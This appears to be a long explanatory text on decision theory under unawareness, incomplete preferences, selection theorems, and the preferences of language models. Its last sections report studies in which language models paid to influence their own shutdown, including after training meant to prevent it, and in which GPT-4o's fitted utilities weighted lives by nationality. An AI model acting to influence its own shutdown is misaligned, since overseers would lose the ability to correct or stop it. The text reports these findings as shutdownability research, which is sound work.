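The regret guarantees cover only problems that an agent can learn by trial and error, so they don't help it choose between the two unmarked doors. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps like these as a big open question that infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to address.

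## Decisions with unforeseen options

The agents in the last few examples don't know all the probabilities, but they know everything they could do and everything they might observe. Real agents rarely know this much. They face unawareness, which means not having considered a possibility at all, rather than having considered it and given it a low probability.

Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg from the earlier examples (A) and may exchange it for the wedding album (B). If it does, there is a 1% chance that somebody will then offer to exchange the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). An agent that knows this can decide at the start how it would respond, so it considers all three outcomes in one decision. An agent that has never thought of the second offer chooses between A and B, then faces a separate choice between B and A− if the offer comes, so it never gets to compare all three outcomes.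 Petersen uses a case like this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* to distinguish a surprise from an unlikely event.

An agent may suspect that it has overlooked something and may give this suspicion a probability, but it can't have a policy for an offer it can't describe. The economist Piermont argues that unawareness produces distinct patterns of choice, and that attempts to model it as ordinary uncertainty will fail, however complex they are.

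### Losses that come from ignorance

Money-pump arguments assume that the agent knows every trade in advance. Thornley notes that an agent without that knowledge may follow a dominated policy even if nothing is wrong with its preferences.

Even an expected utility maximizer can lose in this way. Say it values the egg at 12, the album at 10 and each dollar at 1. It owns the album and pays a visitor a dollar to exchange it for the egg, which leaves it with 11 instead of 10. An hour later, a second visitor arrives who would have made the same exchange for free. Waiting would have left the agent a dollar better off, but it didn't know about the second visitor. Its preferences are complete and consistent, and paying was the best policy in the decision tree it had in mind. So coherence doesn't protect an agent from losing money on unexpected trades, and an observer who sees such losses can't conclude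 that the agent is incoherent.

Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down also relies on foresight. Suppose the agent gives up the egg for the album, and the album then burns in a fire the agent had not imagined. The agent can now have either the egg minus a dollar or nothing. Both are worse than the egg it turned down, so the rule forbids both. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), avoids this problem because it uses the past only to break ties. The agent prefers the egg minus a dollar to nothing, so under DSM it takes the egg minus a dollar.

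Petersen also describes a surprise that makes an agent miss a gain. The agent can go up and get the egg (A), or go down, which seems to yield only the album but actually leads to a choice between the album and the egg with an extra dollar (A+). As in the earlier sweetening case, an agent with gaps that knows the whole tree and follows DSM won't settle for A. If it doesn't know about A+, it may go up and regret it.

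Petersen attributes this to the agent's unawareness rather than to the gap in its preferences, because an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between the egg and the album may also go up. An agent that slightly prefers the egg does worse, because it is certain to go up and miss the dollar.

### Whether surprises force an agent to complete its preferences

The Trammelling Concern is the worry that an agent with preference gaps will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's reply applies to known decision trees but doesn't extend to unforeseen options, because the agent can't have decided in advance how to respond to them.

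If the unforeseen option adds no new outcomes, DSM still allows every available outcome that it allowed before, because any outcome that passes DSM's test in a larger set also passes in a smaller set that contains it. Suppose an agent sets off to collect the album and finds on arrival that it can still switch to the egg. DSM allowed either outcome when the agent set off, and it still allows either one.

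New outcomes can restrict the agent. In the first example, it took the album and then received an unexpected offer of A−. To avoid ending up with something worse than the egg it gave up, it must refuse, as if it preferred the album to A−. Petersen extends DSM to cover such cases with a rule called Global-DSM:

1. Attach the newly discovered choices to the original tree at the point the agent has reached.
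2. Among the options still available, keep those that pass the usual test of strong maximality.
3. If some of these would also have passed at the start of the enlarged tree, drop the ones that would have failed there.

Here the album and A− both pass in step 2. At the start, A− would have failed because the egg was available, so the agent keeps the album. The rule ignores surprises on branches the agent didn't take, since the agent can no longer reach them.

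Petersen then proves three results, all for trees without chance events:

| Proposition | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | No new outcomes appear | DSM leaves the agent as free as before to pick among the acceptable outcomes it can still reach |
| 8 | Preferences are transitive | Under Global-DSM, the agent may pick any available outcome if it can't compare any two of them and no outcome of any kind is better than any of them |
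| 9 | Preferences and comparability are both transitive | The number of outcomes among which Global-DSM always leaves a free choice is at least the number of "comparability classes" |

Transitivity excludes an agent that prefers C to B and B to A but has a preferential gap between A and C. Such an agent might pick A over C, then discover that it can exchange A for B, and realize that it turned down C, which it prefers to B. An agent with complete preferences would avoid this because it would have preferred C to A from the start.

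A comparability class is a group of outcomes that the agent can compare with each other but not with anything outside the group. Suppose each outcome is an egg, an album or a painting, together with a whole number of dollars from $0 to $10, and the agent can compare only outcomes of the same kind. This gives 33 outcomes in three classes. Whatever unforeseen options arise, the agent may choose freely among the three outcomes with $10. Proposition 9 guarantees nothing about the other 30. For example, an agent that chose an album with $0 over an egg with $5 will later refuse an egg with $4.

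Petersen thinks these results suit complicated real decisions, because an agent can be entirely wrong about its tree and still do as well as its knowledge and values allowed. But the assumption that comparability is transitive is very restrictive. An empty box is worse than both the egg and the album, so the agent can compare it with each of them. If comparability were transitive, the agent could then compare the egg with the album. Proposition 9 therefore applies only if no outcome is clearly worse, or clearly better, than members of two different classes. Each class also needs a best member, and it has none if somebody can always add another dollar.

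Petersen left out chance events for lack of time and suspects that they would not meaningfully affect the main conclusions. But chance events make the assumption behind Proposition 9 harder to satisfy. Suppose the egg is worth 10 and the album is worth anything from 8 to 12, so that a coin toss between them is worth 9 to 11 on average. If the agent prefers one gamble to another only when the first is better for every possible value of the album, it has a gap between the toss and the egg. It prefers an egg with $1.50, worth 11.5, to both, so the toss and the plain egg are each comparable with the improved egg but not with each other.

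### Small worlds

Agents also leave things out on purpose. Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities from preferences, contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent that followed the first literally would have to choose a single policy for its whole life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this ridiculous and restricted the theory to "small worlds", simplified models of limited decisions. Each state of a small world groups together many states of the full world. An outcome in a small world, such as owning a car, leads to further choices and chances in the full world.

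Savage's example is a man named Jones, who is thinking of buying a sedan or a convertible. With made-up numbers, the best choice can change each time Jones's model becomes more detailed:

- Jones first considers only the weather. The summer will be sunny with probability 0.6. The convertible is worth 10 in a sunny summer and 2 in a rainy one, and the sedan is worth 6 in both.
- Jones then realizes that the convertible is worth 10 in a sunny summer only if a planned vacation goes ahead, and otherwise 4. The vacation has an even chance of going ahead, whatever the weather.
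- Finally, Jones thinks of waiting until the vacation is settled, then buying the convertible if it goes ahead and the sedan if it doesn't.

| Jones's model | Convertible | Sedan | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 6.8 | 6 | not considered |
| Weather and vacation | 5 | 6 | not considered |
| Weather, vacation and waiting | 5 | 6 | 6.4 |

Jones maximizes expected utility in every row. The coarse model would have ranked the two cars correctly if Jones had valued the convertible in a sunny summer at 7, the average of 10 and 4. But Jones needs the finer model to calculate that average, and an agent can satisfy all the axioms in the coarse model without calculating it.

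Savage also found that an agent can satisfy every axiom in a small world while the theorem gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks inflation is 50% likely and would halve what its winnings can buy. If we describe its bets only in dollars, a dollar without inflation is worth twice as much to the agent as a dollar with it. The agent therefore bets as though "no inflation" had a probability of 2/3. Savage thought such cases would seldom mislead anyone, but he had no practical test for them.

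Later work tries to connect an agent's successive models. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) covers changes in how finely an agent divides up the possibilities and in how many it considers. Its six axioms characterize an agent that maximizes expected utility at every stage and follows three rules for revising its utilities and probabilities between stages.

### Reverse Bayesianism

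New possibilities cause particular trouble for resolute choosers, who keep to policies they adopted when they knew less. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers an advanced AI system that makes a commitment early, then thinks of a possibility that would have made it want a different commitment. It proposes that the system revise its prior to include the new possibility, then use the revised prior to reconsider its commitment. The system needs some other way to revise its prior than the usual updating rule, which only redistributes probability among possibilities it already had in mind.

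*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) uses axioms about choice to derive a rule that preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities when an agent discovers new ones. The new axiom is that an agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same when the set of acts it is considering grows. Suppose an agent believes that a prize is in box 1 with probability 0.6 or in box 2 with probability 0.4. It then discovers a third box and gives it a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.8 must stay in the ratio 3 to 2, so box 1 gets 0.48 and box 2 gets 0.32. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses ordinary updating, which would return the agent to 0.6 and 0.4 if it later learned that box 3 was empty. The rule doesn't determine how much probability box 3 should get.

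The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely, relative to friendship, than it did before.

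Suppose, for example, that you originally thought friendship 20 times as likely as an affair. You expected a secret visit with probability 0.5 if they were having an affair, but only 0.005 if they were friends, so seeing one made an affair 5 times as likely as friendship. Once you think of the party, the probability of a secret visit between friends rises to 0.05, and friendship becomes twice as likely as an affair. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at 5 to 1. Applying the rule to your beliefs from before the visit doesn't help, because it would also preserve the ratio between "affair and secret visit" and "friendship and secret visit", which should change.

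Someone who knew you were about to hear of the party could sell you a ticket that pays $1 if there is an affair for $0.83, then buy it back for $0.33. You would lose $0.50 whether or not there was an affair, but only because the seller knew something you didn't. As with the unexpected visitor, the loss doesn't show that you were irrational, so it doesn't support the rule.

### Why "winning" may not be enough

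If avoiding sure losses can't determine how an agent should revise its prior, it may not determine much else about what the agent should believe. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that no standard of good performance determines which beliefs and decision rule an agent should adopt unless the agent also accepts principles of another kind.

Avoiding dominated policies leaves most of the choice open. An agent could use a set of priors, apply DSM to find the permitted policies, and then pick one by its worst case, by its worst-case regret or by a moral rule. It could also adopt a single prior and maximize expected utility. Neither procedure need lead to a dominated policy, so we need some other reason to prefer one of them. Clifton and DiGiovanni find that other meanings of "winning" don't provide it either:

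- Low regret in the long run assumes that the agent can see how well it did and try again. Someone trying to prevent a permanent catastrophe has only indirect evidence of success and may not get another attempt.
- A good record is evidence about a new problem only if similar mechanisms are at work in it. Trusting one's gut may work for judging people but not for picking stocks. Beliefs about those mechanisms can't all rest on their own records without a regress.
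- Agreement with strong intuitions about what to do doesn't show that a rule has good consequences.

An agent must therefore rely partly on principles such as Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses. Justifying the razor by its past success would be circular, because the hypothesis that the razor works until tomorrow and then stops fits the same record, and the agent's only reason to doubt that hypothesis is the razor itself.

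A follow-up essay, *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), applies this to the claim that precise probabilities lead to better decisions. If "better" means higher expected utility under those probabilities, the claim is circular. The essay's main example is someone who can't say whether campaigning to pause AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. An open letter for a pause then grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. This is some evidence for the pause, but the person may still have no view, just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album.

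### Replies to the argument

Some readers doubted that anyone holds the view that *Winning isn't enough* argues against. One commenter knew of nobody who thinks that avoiding dominated policies is enough to determine what to do. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that they had often met people who settle these questions by asking which beliefs or decision theory perform best.

Another reply is that whole policies are easier to compare than single acts. Suppose a donor will give $1,000 to a cause, and the value of this gift, *m*, could be anything from −5 to 5. An adviser is about to learn something equally likely to raise or lower the value of each $1,000 by 1. If the adviser stays silent, the gift is worth *m* on average. If the adviser recommends giving $2,000 after good news and nothing after bad news, the average value is half of 2(*m* + 1), or *m* + 1. The conditional advice is better for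 every *m*, even though nobody knows whether the cause does any good. So an agent that is clueless about every act may still have to reject the policy of ignoring what it learns.

If the probability of good news could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the conditional advice is no longer better under every prior. At a probability of 0.3 and an *m* of 5, it averages 3.6, while silence averages 4.6. The essay's side replied that research also has side effects, so doing research and then giving conditional advice may not be comparable with doing no research. Another commenter imagined spending five seconds looking up a finished report, with no side effects worth considering. In that case the comparison stands, and the essay's side accepted that it holds in principle.

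The same exchange revealed a drawback of choosing in two steps. Suppose the agent's secondary criterion ranks silence first, unconditional praise for the cause second and conditional advice last. The agent excludes silence because its main criterion ranks conditional advice higher. It then chooses praise, even though its main criterion can't rank praise above silence and its secondary criterion ranks praise below silence. The essay's side said that it was unclear what to do when the two criteria conflict like this, but that no alternative seemed less strange.

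An agent also can't rerun DSM's test on only its current options at every step and break ties however it likes. Defenders of the essay agreed, when asked, that the agent must also exclude policies that were dominated from an earlier point of view. This requirement makes the procedure less flexible than it first appears, and after a surprise, the agent may face options that the earlier point of view didn't include.

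In a more ambitious reply, the commenter argued that the single prior that would make the agent's chosen policy optimal must belong to the agent's own set of priors. The agent should give some probability to having to bet on any question, and it must bet at that prior's odds to avoid a dominated policy. If it may bet only at odds within its set, the prior must be in the set. The essay's side had treated this prior as a mathematical device for describing behavior and saw no reason to consider it a reasonable belief. Even if the commenter is right, the argument doesn't determine which prior the agent should end up with, since a different permitted policy would have a different one.

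Defenders of precise probabilities also point out that the best forecasters of world events give exact numbers and do far better than chance. The follow-up essay replies that this record concerns fairly near events, and quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance at five years. An agent might suspend judgment about whether the skill extends to the distant future.

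Finally, the limits of a set of priors can seem as arbitrary as a single number, since nobody can explain why a range should stop at 0.7 and not 0.71. The follow-up essay accepts that any exact range is partly arbitrary, but argues that settling on one number is more so, because the agent must also choose between ways of weighing the evidence that it has no reason to rank. A commenter objected that deciding which reasons are too weak to count is also a matter of intuition. The author conceded that the balance isn't objective but denied that this favors precise probabilities. Neither appealed to a sure loss, since an agent can avoid one with either precise or imprecise probabilities.

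## What good performance implies about an agent's structure

We learn little about an agent's beliefs from knowing that it avoids sure losses. But if it does well at many different tasks, that alone may imply some facts about how it works.

A selection theorem assumes that an agent performs well, for example that it has low regret across a family of tasks, and derives what its policy or memory must contain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes the term from a 2021 essay by Wentworth. The name reflects the idea that evolution, training and competition select agents for doing well. A coherence theorem instead assumes that the agent never follows a dominated policy, and derives that some prior and utility function fit its choices. An agent with a dogmatic prior is coherent, but it may perform far worse than it could, and then it doesn't satisfy the premise of a selection theorem.

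### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at tasks with many steps must have learned how its environment works. They don't assume any axioms about preferences. Their assumptions are these:

- The environment has finitely many situations, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of what follows each action never change.
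- The agent can get from any situation to any other. This rules out traps like the two unmarked doors.
- Somebody gives the agent a goal, and it follows a deterministic policy for that goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

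Anyone who can find out what the agent would do for different goals can then estimate the probability of each result of each action. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a right button and then have the door open more than *k* times in ten pushes. The first button it presses commits it to one of the two.

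| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

As we raise *k*, an optimal robot switches buttons at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. In general, the switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always close to the average. A less competent robot with *δ* = 0.5 may press the wrong button when *k* is 6 or 7, because the worse option is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

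If *p* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, since each push takes two subgoals and the button takes one. With *p* at 0.7 and *δ* at 0.2, the bound is 0.16 at depth 21 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even for a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is about 0.06 at depth 1,001. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in 1,000 pushes, the bound at depth 1,001 is 0.0016 for *δ* = 0.2. This is larger than the event's probability of 0.001, so the robot need not know that it can happen.

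The theorem doesn't extend to agents that are competent only at goals they must reach immediately after their first action. To open a door at once, a robot needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no useful limits on the probabilities. They add that representation theorems like Savage's usually concern this kind of short-term choice. Savage's theorem can also fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, even though such an agent need not have learned anything.

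The fourth assumption is demanding, because an agent violates it by always failing at even one goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that violate it, in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals. But when an agent's average shortfall was small, a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

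*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize. The extended theorem requires *δ* to be below 1/2, because a robot that chooses its button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time at every either-or goal, and its choices give no information about the door. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose an optimal robot would choose to aim for three openings in a row over one failure, but for one failure over four openings in a row. Then *p*³ is at least 1 − *p* and *p*⁴ is at most 1 − *p*, so *p* is between 0.68 and 0.72.

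### Bets, memory and hidden facts

Nayebi requires low average regret over a set of tests instead of competence at every goal, and includes agents that see only part of their situation. Each test is a series of actions and an event that might follow them. Before the actions take place, the agent bets on whether the event will happen, and it succeeds if the bet is right.

If the better bet wins with probability 1/2 + *m*, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, it falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction

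*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

For an event with probability 0.9, this fraction is about 0.89*w*, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 on that test makes the wrong bet at most 6% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, the fraction is only about 0.04*w*, so an agent could make the wrong bet every time and still have a regret below 0.05. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can predict events whose probabilities are far from 0.5, if the tests include enough of them.

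The same calculation shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that looks the same whether or not somebody locked it earlier. The door opens with probability 0.9 if it is unlocked and 0.1 if it is locked. A robot that saw what happened but kept no record of it must bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret over the two is 0.44 however it bets. Any agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

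Bets at even odds don't reveal how confident the agent is. It bets that a door will open whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that two environments with hidden facts can differ in these probabilities and still have the same optimal bet on every test. The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of success, and to vary that chance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof measures utilities in a similar way. With ten lotteries whose chances of success are evenly spaced, and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

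Cifuentes's theorem also covers environments that the agent can't fully see, but the goals in the theorem depend on the environment's actual state, not on what the agent observes. An agent that sees nothing can do as well as possible at these goals by choosing the right button and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts, so all its knowledge shows in the first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, and that a blind agent wouldn't need to know about the world if its goals concerned only its observations.

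### What remains open about beliefs and goals

Selection theorems restrict an agent's beliefs more than coherence theorems do, because they connect those beliefs to the real environment. But they cover only what the tasks test. Nayebi gives a case in which even perfect performance doesn't settle what a different action would have done. Suppose an agent can press a red or a green switch, and a hidden coin toss affects whether a lamp lights. Both switches might light the lamp on heads, or red might light it on heads and green on tails. Either way, each switch works half the time. If the agent presses red and the lamp lights, its success rates don't show whether green would have worked too.

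As Richens and colleagues point out, a policy also needn't plan with the information it contains. They have shown that someone could reconstruct the probabilities from the robot's choices, but they haven't shown that the robot consults a model when it chooses.

The largest gap concerns the agent's own goals, because in these theorems somebody else supplies the goal and knows what it is. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their method works out a model from a policy and a goal. Each procedure needs two of the three, so if we know only the policy, we can't tell whether a robot that presses the right button when *k* is 7 thinks the door opens more than 70% of the time or just dislikes the left button. An agent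 could even satisfy every assumption by competently pursuing whatever goal it receives, without preferring any goal to another.

Every policy fits some utility function, so a fit alone is not evidence that the policy has a goal. To look for goals, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead compare the probability of getting the policy by choosing a random goal and pursuing it well with the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. In small artificial environments, a program that estimated the ratio of these probabilities relied most on whether the policy stayed where it was. Policies with goals tended to keep more options open. Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B, but there the program only distinguished between versions that had received feedback on one word fragment, ten, or all of them, which is far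 from identifying a goal.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can also ask language models directly what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The procedure was as follows:

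1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it prefers, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
2. Repeat the question with the order swapped, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
3. Fit an average utility and a spread to each outcome. The fitted chance of picking *x* over *y* is the chance that a random draw from *x*'s range exceeds one from *y*'s.
4. Check how well these utilities predict other choices.

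Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with the models' size or their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. More capable models were more coherent on each of these tests:

| Test | Result as capability rose |
|---|---|
| How often three outcomes form a preference cycle | Fell below 1% in the largest models |
| Difference between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | Shrank |
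| Whether the model values a situation according to where it is likely to lead, in 20 small examples | Fit improved |
| How often the model names its highest-utility option in answer to an open question | Rose above 60% |

An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and the models had learned far more consistent rankings. But when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, even the best models often named something other than the option with the highest fitted utility.

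The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively a model answers, and found that larger models were more decisive. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap, and an agent with a gap may still choose the same option every time and so appear decisive.

A good fit doesn't rule out gaps in an agent's preferences either. Suppose the agent with the egg and the album picks at random whenever it has no preference. We can give the three versions of the egg average utilities of 9, 10 and 11 with a tiny spread, and the album an average of 10 with an enormous spread. The fitted formula then correctly predicts that the agent will nearly always choose the egg with an extra dollar over the plain egg, and will choose the album over any version of the egg about half the time. The formula fits almost perfectly, so to detect the gaps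 we would have to examine the spreads or apply the sweetening test.

One result is evidence against coherence. Mazeika and colleagues had the models choose between $1,000 immediately and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. As models grew larger, their choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential one worse. People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which can make an agent's preferences reverse over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of years until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, but prefers $1,500 in eleven years to $1,000 in ten. After ten years it will want to switch, and might pay to do so. Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal. The experiment didn't test whether the models would actually reverse their choices.

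A model's stated principles may also conflict with the utilities fitted to its choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may answer that it has no such preferences when asked directly.

Greater capability mostly went with greater coherence in these models, but this doesn't confirm Omohundro's explanation of the link. The questions were hypothetical, and a model whose stated preferences formed a cycle lost nothing. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Consistent rankings could also come from that text, without any pressure to avoid exploitation.

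### Training agents to keep preferential gaps

If exploitation isn't what makes models coherent, developers may be able to train capable agents that keep some preferential gaps. Thornley's shutdown proposal requires such agents, and it allows gaps only between courses of events that differ in length.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. A run ends after a fixed number of steps, unless the agent moves onto a button that delays the end. In a typical grid, the best coin within reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues wanted the agent to press it half the time, and to take the best available coin either way. By their definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and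 lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

Their reward function makes repetition costly. The agent plays a series of runs on the same grid, and can't tell which run it is in or what it did before. For collecting a coin of value *c* in run *i*, it receives

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and the first four runs were all short. In the fifth, the best coin in a short run earns 0.81 and the best coin in a long run earns about 1.23. The agent would do better by alternating, but it can't remember its last choice, so the best it can do is randomize. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much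 as possible within each. Their agents didn't need many more runs to learn this than ordinary agents needed to learn to collect coins.

These agents trained and performed on the same grid. But Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with designs that were not in the training set. They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the task with five possible answers. Usefulness is the expected fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available at its chosen length. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths.

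| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The networks trained with PPO and A2C, two standard algorithms, were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because randomizing kept them from memorizing the training grids. The neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that always split its choices 79 to 21 would score 0.74, and one that split them 62 to 38 would score 0.96. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the agents as near-optimal on both measures, a description that fits the language model better than the networks.

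In these tasks, choosing randomly between lengths didn't make agents less competent within each length. Random choice could also come from indifference, but the agents kept randomizing on grids where the coins had different values. This suggests a gap in their preferences, like that of the album's owner, who remains undecided when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. No fixed utility for each combination of length and coins would fit an agent that randomized perfectly in this way. A utility function over the whole series of runs does fit, since the training reward is such a function. Utilities that depend on what else was available also fit, because the reward divides each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected.

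The proposal also requires that the agent never pay to change when it shuts down. Suppose its work is worth 5 if it shuts down early and 8 if it shuts down late, and each is equally likely. For a fee of 1, it can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. An expected utility maximizer pays, because the average value after the fee rises from 6.5 to 6.7. Thornley's intended agent ignores the probabilities of early and late shutdown and adds the two values. It refuses, because the total is 13 without the fee and 11 with it. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

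A later summary of their work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test in which two language models could pay to influence shutdown, which their training had not covered:

| Measure | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62, then 0.30 | 0.42, then 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59, then 0.01 | 0.53, then 0.00 |

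The training transferred only partly to the new task. After training, the models still favored interfering about a quarter of the time, whereas an agent of the intended kind would never pay to interfere. The test bears on Wentworth's worry that a machine with gaps in its preferences will settle on one outcome and then defend it. But the models made only one choice per prompt, so the test doesn't show what a model would do over a long task in which it could remember its earlier choices and build on them.
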